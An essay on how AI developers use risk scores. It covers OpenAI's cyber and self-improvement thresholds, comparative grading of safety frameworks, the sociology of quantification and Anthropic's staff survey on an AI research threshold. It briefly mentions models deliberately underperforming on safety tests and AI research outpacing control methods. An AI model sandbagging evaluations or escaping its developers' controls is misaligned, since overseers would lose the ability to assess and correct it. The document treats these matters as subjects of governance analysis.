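# Quantitative Risk Scores in AI Organizations: Accuracy, Settling Disputes and Legitimacy

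## What a risk score is and what it is used for

Companies that develop advanced AI models grade how dangerous those models are. Before a release, their staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended computer network or speed up AI research itself. They record the result as a risk score, which can be a probability, a rating from 1 to 5, a pass or fail against a threshold, or a label such as "low" or "critical". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the grading policies of the twelve companies that had published them by then. California and the European Union now have rules that refer to such policies.

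A team that gives a danger a risk score may learn something about the danger. It may also use the score to settle an argument among its members, or to justify to outsiders a decision it would have made anyway. How far to rely on the score depends partly on which of these is its main use, because a team can settle an argument with a score that is wrong.

### Risk as likelihood and severity

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard on product safety, and applies it to AI. It also draws on the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who split risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is easy to overlook, but a "2% chance of an AI disaster" has no definite meaning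 until someone specifies which disaster, over what period and by what route.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths per year. A 1 in 10 chance per year of an event that kills 100 people also gives an expected harm of 10 deaths per year. The two risks have the same score, but a government might reasonably treat them very differently, which is a good reason to report likelihood and severity alongside their product.

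AI developers mostly measure capability, meaning what a model can do in a test, rather than either of these amounts. Touzet and colleagues point out that capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace it. A model that finds flaws in software may cause a great deal of harm or very little, depending on who gets access to it, what they attack and how well the target is defended. A company that uses a capability score as its measure of risk assumes that these other factors stay constant or matter less than capability.

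### Four kinds of score

A probability is the most informative kind of score and the easiest to show to be wrong, because it can be checked most directly against what happens. For example, a team might estimate a 2% chance that within a year of a model's release someone will use it in a cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage. If the team gave 2% to each of a hundred such events, about two of them should happen. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Developers seldom publish such probabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control over a model, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The grades it publishes describe what a model can do and do not include probabilities.

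Those grades are ordinal ratings, which put dangers in order without measuring the distance between them. OpenAI, for example, sorts models into three tiers of cyberattack capability. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources do, or material help with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that keep small organizations from attacking at scale. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human involvement, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Tier 3 is plainly worse than Tier 2, but the scale can't be used to tell whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Adding or multiplying such ratings therefore gives a result that looks like a measurement but may not be one.

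To get a pass or fail result, a developer picks one point on a scale and checks which side of it a model falls on. AI companies usually pick a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied one in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can be clearly below a threshold (a finding called a rule-out), clearly above it, or too close to tell. OpenAI says it treats a model as above the threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model has crossed it. Twenty-five days after that announcement, following more evaluations, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

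The last kind is the verbal grade. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the testing of three models released in July 2026, OpenAI treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement. A verbal grade is only as informative as its definition. OpenAI's "High" means that a model has crossed a threshold the company has described in writing. Meta has a policy of reducing risk to "moderate levels", but Stelling and colleagues found no definition of "moderate".

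In practice, people mix these kinds of estimate. Touzet and colleagues call an estimate semi-quantitative when someone assigns numbers to descriptive categories. Their example is the UK government's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood categories against impact categories. Risk matrices have well-known defects.

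### What developers score now

Under its main policy, the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The company defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

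Some of the thresholds are fairly concrete. A model is High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical in self-improvement if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. Words like "meaningful" still leave assessors a lot of discretion.

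OpenAI also decides which dangers get a score, and one of its five conditions for tracking a danger is that somebody can measure it. It lists several worrying abilities as research subjects instead of tracking them, including a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and its ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests. OpenAI explains that some items on this list need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards. A reader who sees only the scores would not know that these dangers exist, and people can easily assume that a danger is small because it has no score.

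Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that with this version OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and stopped grading models on persuasion, where recent models had reached medium. Both remaining grades require safeguards. This makes the scale useful for decisions, but it gives less information about models that fall below both grades.

The framework was still in use in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI graded its newest flagship Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol received the same grades except in self-improvement, where it was below High. A revision is coming. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current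 framework.

Other developers score risk differently. The table lists the forms of score that Stelling and colleagues found in policies current in 2025, and the marks they gave the companies. "Risk analysis" is their mark for how well a company sets limits on risk and turns them into measurable thresholds.

| Developer | How it grades danger | Overall mark | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" thresholds in each tracked area | 33% | 28% |
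| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, with scenarios leading to each | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", mostly a single level per danger | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | A harm limit: over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | Likelihood × severity × observability | 16% | 11% |
| Cohere | Likelihood and severity of harms, each rated from Low to Very High | 8% | 5% |

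Google DeepMind ties its levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. It pairs the levels with published security standards for protecting a model from theft, which few other companies do. For misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, it calls its levels exploratory and sets no criteria for how much risk to accept. xAI's limit covers misuse involving weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of its policy also contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version.

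NVIDIA's formula comes closest to the textbook definition of risk, though it adds observability as a third factor. Stelling and colleagues could not find a connection between the formula and any scenario of how harm would occur. Without such a scenario, it is hard to say which event the likelihood refers to. NVIDIA received a low mark for risk analysis, which is a reason not to judge a method by how numerical it looks.

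### How many developers state a numerical limit

Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk organization SaferAI tested the twelve policies against 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as severity multiplied by probability. A company could meet it by promising, for example, to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people below 1 in 10,000. None of the twelve policies includes such a promise. OpenAI, Meta and the coding-model company Magic each got 10% on this criterion for partial steps. OpenAI got its 10% for putting figures on severe harm, but it does not say what probability of that harm it would accept.

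Stelling and colleagues argue that every company that releases a capable model accepts some probability of disaster, because nobody can reduce it to exactly zero. A company that names no figure still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, they argue, but outsiders cannot see it. They add that a stated limit makes it visible when a company later loosens its standards. They also found that no company documents a process for setting its tolerance. Tolerances in words are more common, and all but four of the companies scored 25% or more for having one.

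Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has since changed its policy. The evaluators also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance (who decides and who checks), but only 39% for risk analysis. Companies' failure to copy the leaders therefore only partly explains the low scores for risk analysis, since even the leaders lack good methods.

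These marks are scores too, and they deserve the same scrutiny. The evaluators graded 65 different qualities on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100% and weighted them by their own judgment of what matters. Putting different qualities on one scale is an example of what sociologists call commensuration, and the total depends on the choices made in doing it. The rival assessment AI Lab Watch, which counts more than written policies, gave Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. The evaluators disclose that SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. They also graded documents, so a company with careful habits but a thin policy would do badly. The one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. The finding that no policy states a risk tolerance as severity times probability is much firmer, because anyone can check it by reading the twelve policies.

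### Three jobs a score can do

The first purpose of a risk score is accuracy, which means bringing its users' beliefs closer to the truth than they would have been without it. If this were the main purpose, we would expect someone to compare old scores with what happened later, record the misses and change the method in response. There may be too few AI catastrophes to check scores against, but a team can still check smaller forecasts, such as how soon a model will pass a certain test, how much better novices do at a laboratory task with its help, and how often users get around its safeguards.

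Labels are difficult to compare with outcomes. Suppose OpenAI grades a model High in biology and no attack follows. The grade may have been right and the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been much use to an attacker. Because the grade came with no expected rate of attacks, a year without one isn't evidence for or against it. In the Astra case, OpenAI did a limited kind of checking. It kept gathering evidence after acting on its first finding, as one would expect if it wanted to know the answer, but it was comparing tests with further tests, which can all miss the same thing.

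Settlement means ending a disagreement for practical purposes, so that a team can act, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. It has happened when an argument stops once a score exists, even though the evidence is as weak as before. An observer could check meeting records to see whether people who had doubted the score's inputs still doubted them but went along with the decision. Rules written in advance make settlement easier because the team has already agreed what follows from each grade.

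OpenAI's finding of August 7 worked somewhat like this. After determining that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended its monitoring from evaluations and one type of training to every use of the model with tools. Staff only had to agree that they could not rule out that Astra was Critical, which is much easier than agreeing that it was. Whether anyone objected is not public, so the case is consistent with the finding having settled a dispute but does not prove that it did. Even with a rule, people can still disagree about the grade and the safeguards. The tests alone do not determine the grade, and OpenAI describes the decision on a threshold as a "holistic judgment". Under its rules, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders may approve or reject.

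A decision has legitimacy when people who did not make it accept it as proper. A score produced for an audience is a sign that a company is seeking legitimacy. The score's format follows the audience's requirements, and it may appear only after the company has decided, or in a form that its own staff have no use for. OpenAI's two frameworks are an unusually clear example. The company wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The Preparedness Framework's standard is thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so its money figure is more than a hundred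 times higher.

In cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI's Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, though one might expect the thresholds to differ by about as much as the severity figures do. The company seems to have put an existing judgment into the terms that regulators use, rather than working out afresh which capabilities could kill 50 people. That is defensible, since the figures may serve only to decide which dangers belong in the document, and one set of thresholds is easier to apply than two. Still, the severity figures seem to have little effect on the grading.

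Outsiders may be reassured by a risk score they cannot verify, so their acceptance of it does not show that they can hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current policies may work better for a company's own learning than for letting others hold it to account, because phrases like "may consider" leave too little to verify. The evaluators also note that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

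One score can serve all three purposes within a day. OpenAI's finding on Astra came from tests and expert assessments, led to new precautions, and was published immediately, with the company citing the importance of being "transparent with the public". The finding was more than publicity, because OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements. The question for any particular score is therefore how far it serves each purpose.

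The uses of a risk score can conflict. A team that honestly estimates the probability of a harm at between 0.1% and 10% has described its knowledge well, but has given no one a reason to release the model or hold it back. Replacing the range with the word "moderate" lets the discussion end but hides how uncertain the team was. A regulator who compares companies from year to year will want the scale to stay fixed, but a team that discovers its threshold was in the wrong place ought to move it.

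## Why organizations trust numbers

For decades, historians and sociologists have studied why governments and companies rely so heavily on numbers. Their best-known answer is that numbers help people gain trust they would otherwise struggle to get. If so, an AI developer would have good reason to produce risk scores even if it learned nothing about its models from them.

### Experts under suspicion

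According to a review on the blog Surfing Complexity, the historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that strict quantitative methods are a sign of political weakness, although many people assume that fields adopt them as they mature. Experts whom the public trusts use figures as one input and then decide by judgment, while those it distrusts have to show their work, and a calculation that follows a fixed rule is easy to show. The authority that comes from following such a rule instead of anyone's judgment is called mechanical objectivity. Part of its appeal is that opponents find it harder to accuse the person doing the calculation of favoritism.

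Experts with enough standing can refuse to adopt numerical rules even when outsiders distrust their judgment. In the nineteenth century the British Parliament wanted a way to tell whether an insurance company was sound, since some companies were collecting premiums and then failing before they paid claims. Actuaries from reputable companies testified that no formula could do this and warned that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". They had the political influence to resist. Doctors likewise kept their personal judgment in diagnosis, but regulators were strong enough to make them accept objective tests of drugs. Teachers opposed standardized testing and lost. Porter attributes these different outcomes mainly to how much power the experts had, and much less to how well their work lends itself to measurement.

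The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, is an example of experts who lost their protection. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, so it had little need to standardize its methods. Congress then gave it much more to justify. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) recounts that Congress directed the Corps in 1927 to study every major US river basin, and that the Flood Control Act of 1936 made formal cost-benefit analysis part of its planning. Porter described the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

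Around 1940 utility companies, railroads and other powerful opponents began to attack the Corps's numbers, and the Corps could no longer rely on its reputation. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* adds that politicians and other agencies could challenge American technical experts more easily than their French or British counterparts. Numbers were a convenient answer when someone asked the Corps to explain a decision. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, points out that engineers were using cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up. It is therefore unlikely that the Corps adopted it because economists had shown it to be correct.

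The Corps had to show that a project's benefits exceeded its costs, but this rule left plenty of room for discretion. People fought over how to value the benefits and which items to count as costs. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and prevents $90 million of flood damage. Its ratio of benefits to costs is 0.9, so it fails. If the engineers also count $15 million of boating and fishing on the new lake, the ratio is 1.05 and the dam passes. Both calculations apply the same rule, so all the judgment is in the choice of inputs, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

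Porter's two conditions, distrust and weakness, may help explain AI developers' policies. OpenAI leaves its threshold decisions to judgment, and none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined states a numerical limit on risk. If Porter is right, we would expect this from organizations that many outsiders distrust but cannot yet compel. A simpler explanation is that nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities well enough to commit to a limit.

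### Putting unlike things on one scale

Before the Corps could calculate a ratio, it had to express flood protection, navigation and electricity in dollars. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examined this step, called commensuration, in 1998. Once different things share a scale, people can rank them, add them up and trade one for another. An official with a fixed budget has to make these trades anyway, and a common scale makes them easier to see and to argue about.

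Numerical scores omit whatever doesn't fit the scale. *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that better data would not fully solve this problem, because institutions that collect data at large scale systematically leave out certain kinds of information, even when nobody has biased the sample.

Commensuration, or measuring different things on a common scale, also tends to hide the choices it depends on. *The Sociology of Quantification*, Berman and Hirschman's 2018 review of eight books, observes that people argue openly about these choices while they are trying to establish a new number. Once the number is stable and used by people who didn't make it, they lose sight of the choices. *U.S. News & World Report* publishes its method for ranking law schools, but applicants still treat the school in 24th place as meaningfully worse than the one in 21st. These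 choices can also last a long time. Economists decided some ninety years ago to leave unpaid domestic work out of Gross National Product, and official accounts have still never properly included it.

The problem grows when analysts build numbers out of other numbers, as in indices, ratings and rankings, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called "measures of measures". As Mennicken and Espeland note in *What's New with Numbers?* (2019), these measures aren't necessarily precise, but they look precise, and people use them far from the setting where they originated.

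### Deaths and democracy in one grade

A large study of AI risks published in June 2026 depends on commensuration throughout. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks, ranging from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's estimates and reasons, and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

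For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. Someone who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues defined each level in ten areas of harm. The table gives three of them, and the others include privacy, civil rights and environmental damage.

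| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
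| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The scale puts election interference on the same level as a loss of $10,000. It puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as a loss of $100 million, which a large company might survive without much trouble.

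Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, a category that covers AI abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, and concentration of power at 18.0%. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, their averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. Environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

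Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by average severity. The top five averages lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale, so their order means almost nothing. They are also averages of ordinal ratings, and the steps between those ratings may not be equal.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their scale. They ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression but do not answer. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They suspect that some experts concentrated on one area, such as financial loss, because it was easy to count. After trying the survey on six people, they raised the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.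 They warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, and think that fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study.

The match between deaths and dollars in these four thresholds is arbitrary, and the implied amount per death varies by a factor of 200. Catastrophic harm starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out at $100,000 per death. Severe harm starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. xAI's harm limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion implies $10 million, and OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk, 50 deaths or $1 billion, implies $20 million. None of these organizations proposed a price for a human life, and a threshold with an "or" in it does not have to set one. But giving two outcomes the same grade treats them as equally bad for the purposes of that grade.

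It is therefore hard to say what a "10% chance of catastrophe" refers to. One expert may have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a stock market crash. Each expert gave a single distribution per risk, so readers cannot tell which event the expert had in mind. The scale may also have missed things the experts cared about. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to pick the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was only twentieth by severity. This may be because experts chose risks outside their own field, or because they had concerns that the scale does not capture well.

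The probabilities should also be used cautiously as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes. They chose experts for their knowledge of AI risk, not for their forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They also warn against adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks to conclude that some catastrophe is likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined chance.

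In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold". They are less cautious when they discuss policy, writing that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for the study, lists "risks this large demand stronger controls" among the implications. A level chosen for convenience in comparing distributions has become part of the case for regulation. That case may still be good, since an 8% risk would hardly be reassuring, but it relies on a definition of catastrophe that the people who wrote it doubt.

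The study used a method that aims at consensus, but after three rounds the experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues reported the spread and wrote that the method exposes such disagreements without resolving them. An organization that wanted a number mainly to end an argument would have had little reason to publish that spread.

### Checking and collecting for show

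Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) examines what happens when somebody checks an organization's numbers. *The New Politics of Numbers* (Mennicken and Salais, 2022) uses his phrase "audit explosion" for the spread of formal evaluation systems that try to make elusive things, such as quality, auditable. An auditor can't easily observe whether a hospital gives good care, but can much more easily check that it has a quality procedure and that the staff filled in the forms. Power's concern was that passing such a check reassures people even if nobody has examined the care itself. His *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) makes a related argument about risk management. An organization can turn dangers it does not understand into a list of named risks, each with a responsible manager and a control. Outsiders can then inspect the list, even though the dangers may be just as uncertain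 as before.

A reviewer could confirm that an AI developer ran every test its policy requires, recorded the scores and got the right signatures, even if the tests were unable to detect the dangerous ability they were meant for. Readers of developers' risk reports therefore need to know whether a reviewer examined the model or only the procedure. Procedural checks are still worth having because they can catch a company that skips its tests, and they leave a record for investigators if something goes wrong.

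Organizations may also collect information partly to be seen collecting it. *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) points out that organizations do not seek information only when it is relevant and reliable enough to be worth collecting, as they would if they wanted it only to make better choices. Decision makers often spend a lot of time gathering information and then ignore it, according to a summary of the paper on the management blog Eight to Late (2012). The information works as a symbol, and having a lot of it makes the decision maker look competent. A manager who commissions a long report instead of acting on a hunch will look unlucky rather than reckless if the decision fails.

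Unused information is, on its own, only weak evidence that an organization collects information for show. A company that watches for many different dangers will collect a great deal it never needs, just as most smoke detectors never detect a fire. A better test is whether any result could have changed the decision. If a developer runs forty evaluations but would have released the model regardless of the results, the evaluations are mostly for show. They clearly serve a further purpose when the developer states beforehand which result would stop the release and has stopped one before.

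### Where the argument falls short

A number adopted for social reasons can still be accurate. Regulators could impose objective tests on drugs because they had power over the medical profession, but few people would conclude that a doctor's impressions are a better guide to whether a drug works. The sociologists Yuval Millo and Donald MacKenzie have argued that a financial risk model can also be useful without being accurate. Porter doubted that people are better off when they give up judgment for rules. His history explains why they did so, but it doesn't show which method gives better answers in a particular case.

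A risk score should be compared with whatever people would use in its place. Berman and Hirschman cite New Jersey, which replaced bail hearings with algorithmic risk assessments and saw its jail population fall by roughly 20% in the first six months. They accept that the usual criticisms of such algorithms apply, but they think even a biased one may be an improvement on a bail system that already disadvantaged poor defendants. The example shows why a score's defects are not enough to reject it, although the fall in the jail population does not show that the scores predicted crime accurately.

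Expert judgment behind closed doors also has a poor record in some fields. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts open, quantitative and adversarial American regulation with an informal, paternalistic British style. It attributes Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to set up a database of affected cattle and herds. In that case, officials had too few numbers, and the public had little basis for challenging their reassurances.

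Numbers can give outsiders leverage over an organization. Law schools disliked the *U.S. News* rankings partly because they gave applicants information and so took some power from the schools. Mennicken and Salais argue that research on quantification has often overlooked its use in political mobilization, which French scholars have studied under the name "statactivism". *A number is worth more than a thousand pictures* describes designers who resisted by cynically embracing quantification themselves, though it calls this resistance ambivalent. An employee who believes an AI model is unsafe to release is likewise in a better position if the company has published a threshold than if it has only promised to be careful.

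*Toward New Organizational Sociology of Quantification* (2025) criticizes the dominant view in organizational sociology, which treats quantification as an outside force that enters a field, creates commercial opportunities and changes existing institutions. The review argues that those who produce numbers have to meet the demands of the people they measure, and that collective action can lead to more varied outcomes. Applied to AI, this would mean studying how developers, regulators and independent testers bargain over a threshold, as well as which of them first proposed it.

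Numbers also do not reliably produce trust. Mennicken and Salais cite a US study in which 68% of Donald Trump's supporters distrusted the federal government's economic data, and British research in which 55% of people believed the government was hiding the true number of immigrants in the country. Cost-benefit analysis has a mixed record too. In Washington state's Chehalis Basin, people have fought over flood control for more than a century, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that cost-benefit analysis failed to end the dispute and even added to the gridlock. Cato presents the basin as typical, which one example cannot establish, but the case does show that people can come to distrust a method adopted to remedy distrust.

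These mixed results are consistent with Berman and Hirschman's conclusion that the sociology of quantification was "still very far from having general claims" or a common theoretical language. People ignore many of the numbers that organizations produce and use others to justify decisions they would have made anyway, so it is hard to tell when a number matters. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose book they review, found that a United Nations office had put great effort into human rights indicators that had no real audience. Researchers who study only famous numbers will miss cases like this and overestimate how much influence numbers have. Mennicken and Espeland are less troubled by the lack of a general theory, and caution against unifying accounts because quantification takes so many forms. Either way, nobody can infer why a particular AI company scores its models from the history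 of dams or law schools without evidence about the company itself.

Berman and Hirschman recommend paying closer attention to whom a number is for. The audience matters for accuracy as well as legitimacy, because the people who ask for a number can affect how well others produce it.

Stice-Lusvardi, Hinds and Valentine (2024) spent 20 months observing data analysts at a financial technology company for *Legitimating Illegitimate Practices*. The analysts depended on colleagues in other departments to cooperate with them and to show that data analysis was valuable. Those colleagues often wanted work that the analysts considered illegitimate, including poorly designed experiments and "peeking". Peeking usually means checking an experiment's results early and stopping when they look good, and someone who does it often enough will eventually see an effect that isn't there.

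The analysts sometimes resisted, but more often they complied. They also openly lowered their stated standards, then promoted the weaker methods across the company through standard procedures and software platforms. This complicates Porter's account, in which experts in a weak position accept stricter rules to win trust. These analysts were also in a weak position, but they won acceptance by loosening the rules, because the people whose approval they needed wanted results more than rigor. The study covers a single company and doesn't measure how many wrong conclusions followed, but the analysts themselves thought the methods were bad, which is better evidence of a problem than a sociologist's suspicion would be. Staff who evaluate AI models could face the same pressure if they depend on the goodwill of the teams whose models they grade.

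## How a score settles a disagreement inside a team

A team may disagree for months about whether an AI model is safe, but its company still has to decide whether to release it. A risk score can settle the disagreement by giving the team an easier question to answer.

### From an open question to a decision

People who argue about whether a model is safe may disagree about what it can do, who would misuse it, how well the safeguards work and how much risk is worth taking. Progress on one of these points leaves the others open. So someone narrows the dispute to a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. Colleagues can usually answer such a question even when they disagree about nearly everything else.

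Whoever writes the narrow question decides part of the dispute by choosing which harms it covers. Boholm and Corvellec, in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, describe a risk as a relationship between something that threatens and something that people value. From a case study of railway planning, they argue that managing risk depends on what people value, how they value it and who they are. A question about a researcher's job covers some of the ways a model could do harm and leaves out others.

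The team then combines the individual answers, and its method can determine the result. Suppose three reviewers agree that a release is dangerous if and only if the model can help attackers and attackers can get around the safeguards. Ana believes both. Ben believes the model can help attackers but expects the safeguards to hold. Carla expects the safeguards to fail but doubts that the model can help attackers. If they vote on whether the release is dangerous, it passes as safe by two votes to one. If they vote on each condition separately, with the same beliefs, Ana and Ben form a majority on the first and Ana and Carla on the second, so the team concludes that the release is dangerous.

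A rule then turns the result into a decision, as when OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model graded High. A reviewer who still thinks the model is dangerous can't change the decision by repeating the original argument. They have to show that the question was badly worded, that the wrong people answered it or that someone miscounted. Many people will let the matter drop, because such a challenge takes more work and can seem ungracious from someone who accepted the procedure before seeing the result.

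A team can settle a dispute while its members still disagree. Carla, for example, might accept the vote but still think the safeguards are weak. If new test results persuade her that the safeguards work, the team agrees on that point, but it could still be wrong because the tests may be misleading. Checking whether the decision was right requires evidence about the model that does not come from the team's opinions.

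Settling disputes quickly is sometimes the stated purpose of a score. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's submission to a US government commission on AI and national security, proposed that AI teams use a risk matrix to "make fast and effective determinations" about which problems to work on. The institute argued that engineers with deadlines can find the list of ethical concerns overwhelming, and that people in many different jobs can use a simple grid. To make the matrix more accurate, it wanted teams to fill it with data from earlier projects and review afterwards whether the recommendations had helped, though it conceded that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without them. The submission is a proposal and doesn't show that a matrix has had the effects the institute hoped for.

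### A survey of sixteen researchers

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is unusually well documented. The company's policy at the time set a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. The worry is that a model able to do AI research could speed up progress until the company's methods for assessing and controlling its models no longer worked.

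Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher, reasoning that a model that fails tasks a junior researcher can do cannot replace one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Opus 4.6, shows that the model passed too many of these tests to rule this out. It made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's solution. In an exercise in optimizing low-level code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, and Anthropic would have felt confident in a rule-out only if the score had been below 0.6. It still failed some tests. For example, the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language handled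 only 66% of the complex test cases, and passing required 90%. But Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer gave useful evidence that the model was below the threshold.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of sixteen members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it take actions and manage long tasks). Answering yes meant putting the probability above 50%. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This time the company included people from infrastructure and general research, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less are less able to judge it.

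Eleven of the sixteen said replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible with existing tools. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. The system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

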